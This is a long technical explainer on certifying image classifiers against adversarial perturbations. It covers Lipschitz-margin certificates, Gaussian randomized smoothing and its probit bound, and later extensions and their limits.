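# Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certification: the theory that links them and the methods that combine them

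## Two ways to certify a classifier, as they stood in early 2019

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certification are two methods for proving that a small change to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. A classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Lipschitz certification uses a bound on how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer.

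Researchers want proofs of robustness because of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input chosen to make a classifier err, often too small for a person to notice. Many defences have been proposed and tested against the attacks of the day, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. Withstanding one attack doesn't show that a defence will withstand others, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those nobody has thought to look for.

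A perturbation δ has one entry δᵢ for each number in the input (in a colour image, one for each pixel and colour channel). Its size can be measured by its ℓ1 length, which is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …, or by its ℓ2 length, which is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value across its whole range gives a length of 1 on both measures. Changing 100 values by 0.1 each gives an ℓ2 length of 1 but an ℓ1 length of 10. Most work on smoothing and Lipschitz bounds uses ℓ2, so distances below are ℓ2 unless marked otherwise.

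A certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same, whether or not it is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the Lipschitz approach, points out that a confidently wrong network is certified to stay wrong throughout a neighbourhood. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an infinite certified radius at every input. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. On ten equally common classes, the cat classifier would score 10% at every ε.

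### The certificate from a Lipschitz constant

A network normally computes a list of scores F(x), one per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest. The margin is the top score minus the runner-up's. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so that for every x and δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖.

A constant that holds for all inputs is global; a local constant holds only within a stated region, and can be much smaller.

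A large margin does not guarantee robustness when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

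Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned margin and constant into a radius. Suppose a perturbation changes the top class's score by a and some rival's score by b. The whole output vector moves by at most L‖δ‖, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖. The gap between the two scores can shrink by at most |a| + |b|, and for a fixed value of a² + b² that sum is largest when the two changes are equal in size, which gives |a| + |b| ≤ √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore holds as long as √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin:

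radius = margin / (√2·L).

If the margin is 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. A perturbation of that length can move the output by at most 0.354. The most damaging move of that size lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the rival score by 0.25, which makes the two scores equal. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, Tsuzuku and colleagues apply the argument to the raw scores.

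The difficulty is finding L. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an easy upper bound. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, together they stretch distances by at most a factor of 6. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

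On ordinary networks the product is far too large. The input direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most, yet the product assumes that these directions line up through every layer. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million. On a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed an upper bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find by search. Since a search can miss the steepest point, 40 may overstate the looseness somewhat. The median certified radius was only 0.012, while the median successful attack had a length of 0.97.

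The remedy is to build or train the network so that the bound is small and close to the truth. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Orthogonal layers use matrices whose singular values all equal 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. A stack of such layers with ReLU between them has L ≤ 1 by construction. Designers can also add a penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonality during training, but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the constant is no longer exactly 1. The standard iterative method for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early therefore makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

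A small Lipschitz constant L achieves little alone, since shrinking every score shrinks the margin too, so training has to increase the margin relative to L. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they wanted to certify. The correct class then had to lead by enough to be certified at c. On their small network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, and the upper bound on L came within a factor of 1.42 of the steepest slope found. Most of the improvement came from changing the network, since the certificate was the same in both cases.

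Scaling up was harder. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a 16-layer wide residual network trained this way had a median certified radius of just over 0.029. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for the same network trained with plain weight decay. A modified version reached a median radius above 0.08, but its accuracy dropped to 86%.

### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

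Randomized smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how one reads its answer. The ordinary network is the base classifier. To classify x, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every input coordinate and ask which class the base classifier returns most often over all such noisy copies. That class is the smoothed classifier's prediction. (Some versions average the base classifier's scores in place of its votes.)

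Moving the input by δ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot differ by much whatever the base classifier does, and a class with a large enough lead keeps it. The noise is much larger than the perturbations in question. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, has a length of about 28, while the perturbations have a length of around 1. A network trained only on clean images tends to fail on such noisy inputs, so the base classifier is usually trained on noisy images at the same σ.

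*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first certificate of this kind. Differential privacy randomizes a computation on a database so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of the results. The paper treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. For perturbations up to a given size, the privacy guarantee ensures that any probability rises to at most eᵃ times its original value plus a small allowance b. Such a perturbation cannot change the prediction if the top class's average score exceeds e²ᵃ times the runner-up's plus (1 + eᵃ)·b.

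They could add the noise to the image or after an early layer. If they added it after a layer, they had to scale it to the layer's sensitivity, the largest ratio of output change to input change, which is the layer's Lipschitz constant. For ℓ2, they held this constant at 1 during training by projecting the weights towards orthogonality. The earliest smoothing certificate therefore already combined a Lipschitz-bounded layer with random noise. The method gave the first certified bounds for a large network on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached 60% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 but reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

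The privacy argument certified much less robustness than the classifier had. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) closed part of this gap with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two Gaussian distributions, the divergence grows with ‖δ‖²/σ². The predicted class can change only if the divergence passes a threshold that depends on the two largest class probabilities, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives a larger radius than the privacy argument does. The paper also gave a certificate for ℓ1 perturbations using Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. If the noise has scale λ and the two largest class probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the ℓ1 radius is −λ·ln(1 − p₁ + p₂).

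Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible ℓ2 radius for Gaussian noise. Let p₁ be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class on a noisy copy of x, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within

radius = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Because the runner-up can have at most the probability that the top class leaves over, one may put 1 − p₁ in place of p₂, and the formula collapses to

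radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁).

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.53 and the simple one 0.42. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) soon derived the same radius from a Lipschitz property of the smoothed classifier.

Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius is valid if p₁ and p₂ are all one knows about the base classifier. Some base classifier with those probabilities changes its smoothed answer just beyond the radius. A particular base classifier may still keep the same smoothed answer much farther out, and Cohen and colleagues construct one whose smoothed answer is the same everywhere, although the formula certifies a radius as close to zero as one likes. A method that certifies a larger radius must therefore use some further fact about the base classifier,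 and a bound on its Lipschitz constant is an obvious candidate.

### Certifying from a finite sample

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate must use samples. Cohen and colleagues' procedure first runs the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and takes the class with the most votes as the candidate top class. It then draws a fresh batch, 100,000 in the experiments, and counts the votes for that class. The second batch must be separate because a class chosen for getting the most votes in a sample tends to have a larger share of the votes in that sample than its true probability.

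The procedure uses the count to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p₁, which is an exact confidence bound for a proportion. Given k votes out of n, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α, the accepted risk of error. The bound exceeds the true p₁ with probability at most α. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. A wrong guess in the first batch usually leads to an abstention, because the wrong class gets less than half of the votes. Cohen and colleagues use the simple radius because they observed that most of the votes lost by the top class go to a single other class, so 1 − p₁ is a reasonable approximation of p₂.

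For fixed n, σ and α, the Clopper–Pearson bound caps the certified radius, even for a constant base classifier, whose true radius is infinite. If all n votes go to one class, an event with probability pⁿ, the bound solves pⁿ = α and equals α^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 1,000 samples, the bound is 0.9931, its probit is 2.46, and the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 samples, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about 1.91. A million samples would raise the radius only to 2.17.

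Away from this extreme, estimating p₁ from samples lowers the certified radius only slightly. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to the top class, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.14, against 1.16 if p₁ were known to be exactly 0.99. The loss is larger near p₁ = 1, where the probit climbs steeply, so a tiny uncertainty about p₁ becomes a large one about the radius for the inputs on which the network is most reliable. Requiring more confidence has a comparatively small effect. Cutting α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the ceiling at 100,000 samples from 1.91 to 1.82.

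Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer residual network as the base classifier, show the ceiling. The accuracies below are from their paper, and the ceilings follow from the formula with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001.

| Noise level σ | Largest radius the samples allow | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
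| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% |

At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is still 25% at a radius of 0.75, but it falls to zero before the radius reaches 1.0. More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it also obscures the object in the picture, and accuracy at radius 0 falls from 83% in the top row of the table to 47% in the bottom row. On ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 reached 49% certified accuracy and 67% ordinary accuracy. No other kind of certificate had been shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

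Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues supplied, on SVHN, and smoothing had the higher certified accuracy. Smoothing used a larger base network, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from the certificate and how much from the model. Still, much of the benefit of smoothing was that it allowed larger models. The Lipschitz certificate requires a network whose constant is both known and small, and in early 2019 the networks that met this condition were less accurate as a result. The requirement also rules out some designs entirely, including the standard attention layer at the core of the transformer architecture, which has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

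In return, the Lipschitz certificate takes a single pass through the network once L is known, and it is deterministic if L is a valid upper bound. Smoothing needed 100,100 passes per certificate, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. Predicting a class without a radius, using 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, took only 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. Each smoothing certificate also had a chance of up to α of being wrong. At α = 0.001, that allows an average of up to ten false certificates over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with no way to tell which ones they are.

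## Proofs in 2019 that Gaussian smoothing makes any classifier Lipschitz

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant may be unknown or infinite. Averaging the classifier's output over Gaussian noise produces a smoothed score with a finite Lipschitz constant, and the bound on that constant depends only on the noise level. Salman and colleagues proved two such bounds in an appendix to their 2019 paper. The linear bound limits the slope of the smoothed score. The probit bound limits the slope of the score's probit and implies the certified radius that Cohen and colleagues had derived differently.

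Take a single class, and let f(x) be the base classifier's score for it, a number between 0 and 1. The score may be a softmax probability, or a vote that equals 1 when the classifier returns the class and 0 when it does not. The smoothed score is

p(x) = E[f(x + Z)],

where Z is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate and E denotes the average over that noise. Mathematicians know this operation as the Weierstrass transform. It also describes how heat diffuses, turning a sharp edge between hot and cold into a gradual change. In the same way, a base classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at its decision boundary has a smoothed score that climbs gradually across it.

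### The slope of the smoothed score

To find the gradient of p, write the average as an integral over the noisy inputs t = x + Z:

p(x) = ∫ f(t) · (Gaussian density at t, centred on x) dt.

Here x appears only as the centre of the density. The density is smooth, so one can differentiate the integral even when f has jumps. It is proportional to exp(−‖t − x‖²/2σ²), and differentiating that with respect to x multiplies it by (t − x)/σ². Because t − x is just the noise Z,

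∇p(x) = E[f(x + Z)·Z] / σ².

This identity, known as Stein's lemma, expresses the gradient as an average of the noise vectors, each weighted by the base classifier's score on the corresponding noisy input. If noise in some direction tends to raise the score, the gradient points that way.

The slope of p along a direction u of length 1 is therefore E[f(x + Z)·(u·Z)]/σ², where u·Z is the component of the noise along u. That component is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ, whether the image has ten coordinates or 150,000. As f lies between 0 and 1, the slope is at most E|u·Z|/σ². The average absolute value of such a variable is σ·√(2/π), so

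L ≤ √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ.

Salman and colleagues state the linear bound with this constant, but it is twice as large as it needs to be. The noise is as likely to point along u as against it, so u·Z averages to zero, and subtracting a fixed number from f leaves the slope unchanged. Subtract ½. The quantity f − ½ never exceeds ½ in absolute value, and the same argument now gives

L ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ

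with no further assumption about the classifier.

The halved constant is the best possible. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, studied averages of vectors whose length is at most F and proved that the Lipschitz constant is at most F·√(2/π)/σ. Setting F = ½ gives the halved value. They showed that the bound is tight with a function that takes one value on one side of a point and the opposite value on the other. The corresponding classifier scores 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, and its smoothed score has a slope of exactly 1/(σ√(2π)) at the plane.

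### The probit of the smoothed score

In that example, the smoothed score is ½ at the plane and flattens out farther away as it approaches 0 or 1. The probit bound follows from the steepest slope the smoothed score can have at a point where its value is p.

By Stein's lemma, the problem is to maximize E[f(x + Z)·(u·Z)] over all functions f with values between 0 and 1 and with E[f(x + Z)] = p. Since the constraint fixes the average value of f, the best choice is to set f(x + Z) = 1 where u·Z is at least some threshold c and 0 elsewhere, with c chosen to satisfy the constraint. The optimal base classifier h therefore equals 1 on a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a plane, and 0 elsewhere.

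Salman and colleagues prove that h is optimal by an exchange argument: if some other f were the maximizer, moving its weight from vectors where u·Z is small to vectors where it is large would improve it. There is also a short direct proof. When u·Z is above the threshold c, h = 1, so h − f ≥ 0. When u·Z is below c, h = 0, so h − f ≤ 0. The product (h − f)·(u·Z − c) is therefore never negative, and neither is its average. Since h and f both average to p, the term with c vanishes, which leaves E[h·(u·Z)] ≥ E[f·(u·Z)].

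To use exactly the budget p, the threshold must be c = −σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Integrating the normal density above it gives a payout of σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve. Dividing by σ², as Stein's lemma requires, gives

slope of p at x ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.

At p = ½ this bound equals the halved constant above, and it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The chain rule multiplies it by the derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p, which is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) and cancels the bound's factor of φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). So the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ, at every x and for every base classifier. For a half-space, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is a straight line of slope exactly 1/σ, so this constant cannot be improved either.

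Let p₁ and p₂ be the smoothed scores of the top class and the runner-up. A perturbation of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p₁) and raises Φ⁻¹(p₂) by at most r/σ each. The top class therefore keeps the higher score while r is smaller than (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which is Cohen and colleagues' radius.

Cohen and colleagues had obtained it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart. The Lipschitz proof is shorter and covers averaged softmax scores as well as votes.

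In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues use this derivation to treat smoothing as a Lipschitz method. They take the probits as the scores of a new network. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ and the difference between any two has a constant of 2/σ, so dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the radius, much as it does for a network with bounded layers. They note that smoothing imposes the Lipschitz constraint through convolution rather than through the network's construction.

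Half-spaces are also the extreme case in an older theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set has Gaussian probability Φ(a), adding every point within distance r of it raises the probability to at least Φ(a + r), and a half-space attains this minimum. Under the probit bound, shifting the set by a distance r instead of enlarging it raises the probability to at most Φ(a + r), and a half-space attains this maximum too.

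### A proof that starts from the smoothing guarantee

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, independently proved the 1/σ bound without using derivatives. They studied saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by its influence on the network's decision. An attacker can change such a map drastically without changing the predicted class. To certify a map, they needed to show that one pixel's averaged score would stay above another's. Cohen and colleagues' theorem did not cover this case as stated, because it compares the probabilities of mutually exclusive classes, and two pixels can both have high scores.

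Their proof first replaces each score f(x), which lies between 0 and 1, with the toss of a biased coin that comes up heads with probability f(x). When Gaussian noise is added to x before the toss, the overall probability of heads is the smoothed score p(x). The toss is a random function of the input with two outcomes, so a lemma in Cohen and colleagues' paper applies to it. By that lemma, if heads is at least as likely as the noisy input landing in a half-space that faces away from the perturbation δ when the noise is centred on x, the same is true when the noise is centred on x + δ.

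It remains to choose a half-space whose probability at x is exactly p(x). Its boundary is perpendicular to δ, so the shift lowers its probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the lemma, p(x + δ) cannot be smaller than this. The mirror-image half-space gives the upper limit Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ), and taking the probit of both limits yields

|Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

Salman and colleagues derived the certified radius from the Lipschitz bound, and Levine and colleagues derived the Lipschitz bound from the smoothing guarantee. For Gaussian noise the bound and the guarantee are equivalent, so treating smoothing as a Lipschitz method does not by itself enlarge the certified radius. A tighter constant is possible if the base classifier is itself Lipschitz.

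### How much the probit adds

With two classes, the prediction changes when the top class's smoothed score falls to ½. The linear bound then gives a radius of σ√(2π)·(p − ½), and the probit bound gives σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Wu and colleagues' paper contains a third bound that falls between the other two. Before simplifying it to a constant, they show that a move of length r changes a single score by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1. This is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two Gaussian distributions with centres r apart assign to the same event. The table gives all three radii at σ = 0.5 and the smoothed score's steepest possible slope at each value of p.

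| Smoothed score p | Steepest possible slope at p | Radius from the linear bound | Radius from Wu and colleagues' bound | Radius from the probit bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.625 | 0.673 | 1.545 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | 0.627 | 0.674 | no limit |

The linear bound can never certify a radius above 0.627 at this noise level. It allows the score to fall from at most 1 to ½ at a constant rate of 0.80 per unit of distance, and 0.5/0.80 is about 0.627. No smoothed classifier's score can fall that fast all the way, because a slope of 0.80 is possible only where the score is ½. From 0.99, the score can at first fall at a rate of at most 0.053. The fall can speed up as the score drops, but reaching ½ still takes a distance of at least 1.163. As the starting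 score approaches 1, the slow part of the descent lengthens and the certified radius grows without limit.

Wu and colleagues' bound accounts for the score's changing slope but doesn't use its starting value, p. The bound's worst case is a score that passes symmetrically through ½, for instance from 0.25 to 0.75, which a score starting at 0.99 cannot do. Almost all of the gain for confident predictions therefore comes from using p.

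Salman and colleagues remark that their two lemmas give the same guarantee when the gap between the classes is small. The first row of the table shows that this is true with the halved constant, but with the constant they print, the linear radius is half as large. They also give the linear bound's limit as ½√(π/2), or about 0.627, for σ = 1 and the unhalved constant. This matches the table's figure only because the table halves both σ and the constant, and the two changes cancel out.

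### What sampling and training still have to supply

Both Lipschitz bounds hold for the exact average p(x) but not for an average over a finite set of noise vectors. If the scores are votes, the average of n votes jumps by 1/n whenever one noisy copy of the input crosses a decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The certificate therefore has two parts. Sampling at x supplies the lower confidence bound on p(x), and the Lipschitz bound extends it to every perturbation within the radius at once. No sampling at the perturbed inputs is necessary, and the risk α does not grow with the number of perturbations covered. But the certificate remains probabilistic, as Brau and colleagues stress, because the smoothed function has no closed form. (For ℓ1 distance, uniform noise has a Lipschitz bound of its own and leads to averages that can be computed exactly.)

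The number of samples needed depends on how many averages must be estimated. Classification with the simple radius needs one. A saliency map for an ImageNet picture has 150,528 entries, and Levine and colleagues wanted 95% confidence in all of them together. They started from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies, and whose inventors suggested 50 copies. With 50, each entry is uncertain by 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two entries must differ by 0.79 before the certificate allows for any perturbation. With 8,192 copies, the uncertainty falls to 0.031. Even then, the certificates for a version of SmoothGrad rescaled to run from 0 to 1 were nearly worthless. They became useful only when Levine and colleagues set the largest entries of each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging.

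For a fixed noise level, the constant 1/σ does not depend on the network, so the radius can grow only if training moves p closer to 1. Salman and colleagues' main contribution was a training method that does this. At each step they searched for a small perturbation that lowered the smoothed classifier's score for the correct class, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. They certified the results with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, unchanged, so all of the gain came from a better base classifier. Taking the best model at each radius, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. On ImageNet it rose from 49% to 56% at 0.5.

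Salman and colleagues also used Stein's lemma as a second way to search for perturbations. Averaging noise vectors weighted by their scores estimates the gradient of the smoothed score without differentiating the network, and the estimate is correct on average even when the scores are votes. The attack was weak in practice, and they suspect this is because the estimate varies too much between batches of noise. They differentiated through the network instead.

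### Embeddings and image transformations

In few-shot learning, a network must recognise classes from only a handful of examples. One type of network maps each image to a vector called an embedding, averages the embeddings of each class's examples into a prototype, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) smoothed such a network by averaging the embeddings of noisy copies of each image.

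Pautov and colleagues extended the linear bound to vectors by moving the input in one direction at a time and rotating the coordinates so that only the noise along that direction matters. A direct extension would involve the length of a whole Gaussian vector, which grows with the dimension. With their method, the constant for embeddings of length 1 is √(2/π)/σ in any dimension. This constant cannot be halved, because a unit vector can flip to its opposite, a change of length 2. The certified radius is γ divided by this constant, or about 1.25·σ·γ, where γ is the distance from the smoothed embedding to the nearest boundary between two prototypes.

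There is a slip in the formula for γ. For an embedding g with nearest prototypes c₁ and c₂, the distance to the boundary is

γ = (‖g − c₂‖² − ‖g − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

Pautov and colleagues print the length in the denominator as squared in both the theorem and the algorithm. When two prototypes are less than 1 apart, this makes the radius too large, and the certificate would be invalid.

Estimating these distances also takes care, because the mean distance from noisy embeddings to a prototype is not the distance from the mean embedding to the prototype. Pautov and colleagues average two independent batches of noisy embeddings, subtract the prototype from each average, and take the dot product of the results. The expected value of this product is the squared distance from the mean embedding to the prototype. Certification took about 0.04 seconds per image with 1,000 noisy copies and about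 4.7 seconds with 100,000. On three few-shot benchmarks, the procedure reached no decision for 1.2% to 3.8% of images.

Wu and colleagues treated image retrieval, which succeeds when the stored image nearest to a query shows the same class of object. Let d be the distance from the query's embedding to the nearest wrong-class image minus the distance to the nearest right-class image. The answer stays correct if the query's embedding moves by less than d/2. For embeddings of length at most F, their bound gives a radius of 2σ·Φ⁻¹(½ + d/(8F)). Since d is at most 2F, this radius is at most 1.35σ, whereas the probit radius for a classifier has no upper limit.

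The probit bound can be recovered for nearest-prototype classification. Which of two prototypes is nearer depends only on the embedding's component along the line joining them. For a unit embedding, this component lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a score between 0 and 1. The probit bound applies to that score and gives a radius at least as large as the one from the linear bound.

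The same reasoning works when the attacker changes an image's brightness, contrast or position instead of adding arbitrary pixel noise. In the 2024 conference paper *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues smooth over random settings of the transformation and bound how fast the smoothed score changes with the setting. They require that two transformations in a row be equivalent to a single one. For example, brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3.

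Korzh and colleagues derive their bound in the same way as the probit bound, by fixing the current smoothed score and finding the base classifier that would make it change fastest. With Gaussian noise, each noise vector is weighted by its component along u. For a general transformation, the weight is the rate at which the log-probability of the transformed image changes with the setting. A closed form may not exist, so they sample many weights, sort them from largest to smallest, and assign a score of 1 to the largest until the average score reaches the fixed value. Integrating the resulting bound gives a function that replaces Φ⁻¹, and for additive changes with Gaussian noise it equals Φ⁻¹. Because the bound is approximated numerically, the certificate has a source of error besides the sampled score.

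On 500 ImageNet photographs, the method certified 69% against brightness changes of up to 0.4, compared with 68% and 67% for two earlier methods. For shifts of up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, it certified 49%, compared with 28% and 45%. Its largest gains and lowest scores both came on combinations of changes. For the same 56-pixel shifts combined with smaller brightness changes, it certified 46%, compared with 2% for the only earlier method that covered that combination. With contrast changes added, it certified 6%, even though shifts were limited to 15 pixels. Korzh and colleagues explain that this much smoothing often pushes the correct class's score below ½, where their certificate does not apply.

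In all of these extensions, the noise and the attacker change the same quantity. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) applies the linear bound where this condition fails. It feeds Gaussian noise into a generative model, which turns each noise vector into an image, and averages a classifier's margin over the generated images. Stein's lemma bounds how that average changes when the noise vector shifts. The paper uses the same constant for perturbations of the generated images, which does not follow. If a generator produced the same image for every noise vector, averaging would smooth nothing, and the classifier's margin could fall as steeply around that image as it does without smoothing.

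## Attempts from 2020 on to get more than one global constant allows

The probit bound uses two numbers to certify a radius: the smoothed score p at the input x and a noise level σ that is the same for all inputs. From 2020 on, researchers tried to get larger radii by relaxing one restriction or the other. Some measured the gradient of the smoothed score at x as well as its value, and others let σ vary from input to input. (Later work also tried to use the base network's own Lipschitz constant.)

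### Adding the gradient of the smoothed score

The probit radius assumes the worst case, in which the base classifier is a half-space and the smoothed score has the steepest slope possible for its value. If the measured slope is smaller, the base classifier cannot be a half-space, and a larger radius should be provable. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) calculated how much larger the radius can be in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*.

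They fix the score p and the length G of its gradient, then look for the base classifier whose smoothed score can fall fastest. The worst case is a slice. The classifier returns the top class between two parallel planes and another class on both outer sides. One wrong region lies in the direction of the attack. The other lies behind x and brings the slope at x down to G. If a is the probability that a noisy copy lands in the region behind x, then a must satisfy

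φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = σG.

After a move of length r, the smoothed score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ),

and the certified radius is the r at which this equals ½. When G takes its largest possible value, a is zero and the radius is the usual σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The formula relies on a limit on curvature. If a smoothed score is flat at x, it cannot become steep immediately nearby. Smoothed classifiers therefore satisfy a stricter condition than the 1/σ bound alone. Levine and colleagues point out that smoothing cannot approximate every Lipschitz function, because some bend too sharply.

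The gain is largest when the gradient is zero, which makes the two wrong regions equally large. The table gives the radii at σ = 0.5.

| Smoothed score p | Radius from p alone | Radius if the gradient is also zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.127 | 0.340 |
| 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.634 |
| 0.9 | 0.641 | 0.822 |
| 0.99 | 1.163 | 1.288 |
| 0.999 | 1.545 | 1.645 |

At p = 0.6 the radius more than doubles, but the absolute gain is always less than half of σ, and at p = 0.999 the radius grows by only 6%. Most inputs will gain less, because these figures require a zero gradient, which occurs only where the score is level, such as at a peak. The bound is also tight. For every possible pair of p and G, some base classifier attains it, so no proof can certify a larger radius from p and G alone. Levine and colleagues present this as a negative result.

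Estimating G takes many samples. By Stein's lemma, the gradient is an average of noise vectors weighted by votes, and the certificate needs an upper bound on its length. To estimate this length, Levine and colleagues group the samples into pairs and average the dot products of the two weighted noise vectors in each pair. The number of samples needed is proportional to the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image and 100,000 samples, their error formula leaves G uncertain by about 1.6/σ, four times the steepest slope that any smoothed score can have. They tested the method on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and even there they needed 10 million samples per image to enlarge the radii significantly.

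Their alternative, dipole smoothing, evaluates the base classifier at x + Z and at the mirror-image point x − Z. If both are misclassified, no single perturbation can move x towards both, so errors that come in opposite pairs reduce the certified radius less. The certificate uses the share of pairs with two correct votes and the share with one, and the number of samples it needs does not depend explicitly on the dimension. The gain is small unless errors tend to occur in pairs. If p = 0.9 and errors at opposite points are independent, the radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.641 to about 0.655. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method improved results modestly, mainly for images with small radii. Where every vote was correct, it slightly lowered the radius, from 1.91 to 1.89 at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples, because it has half as many independent samples and two quantities to estimate.

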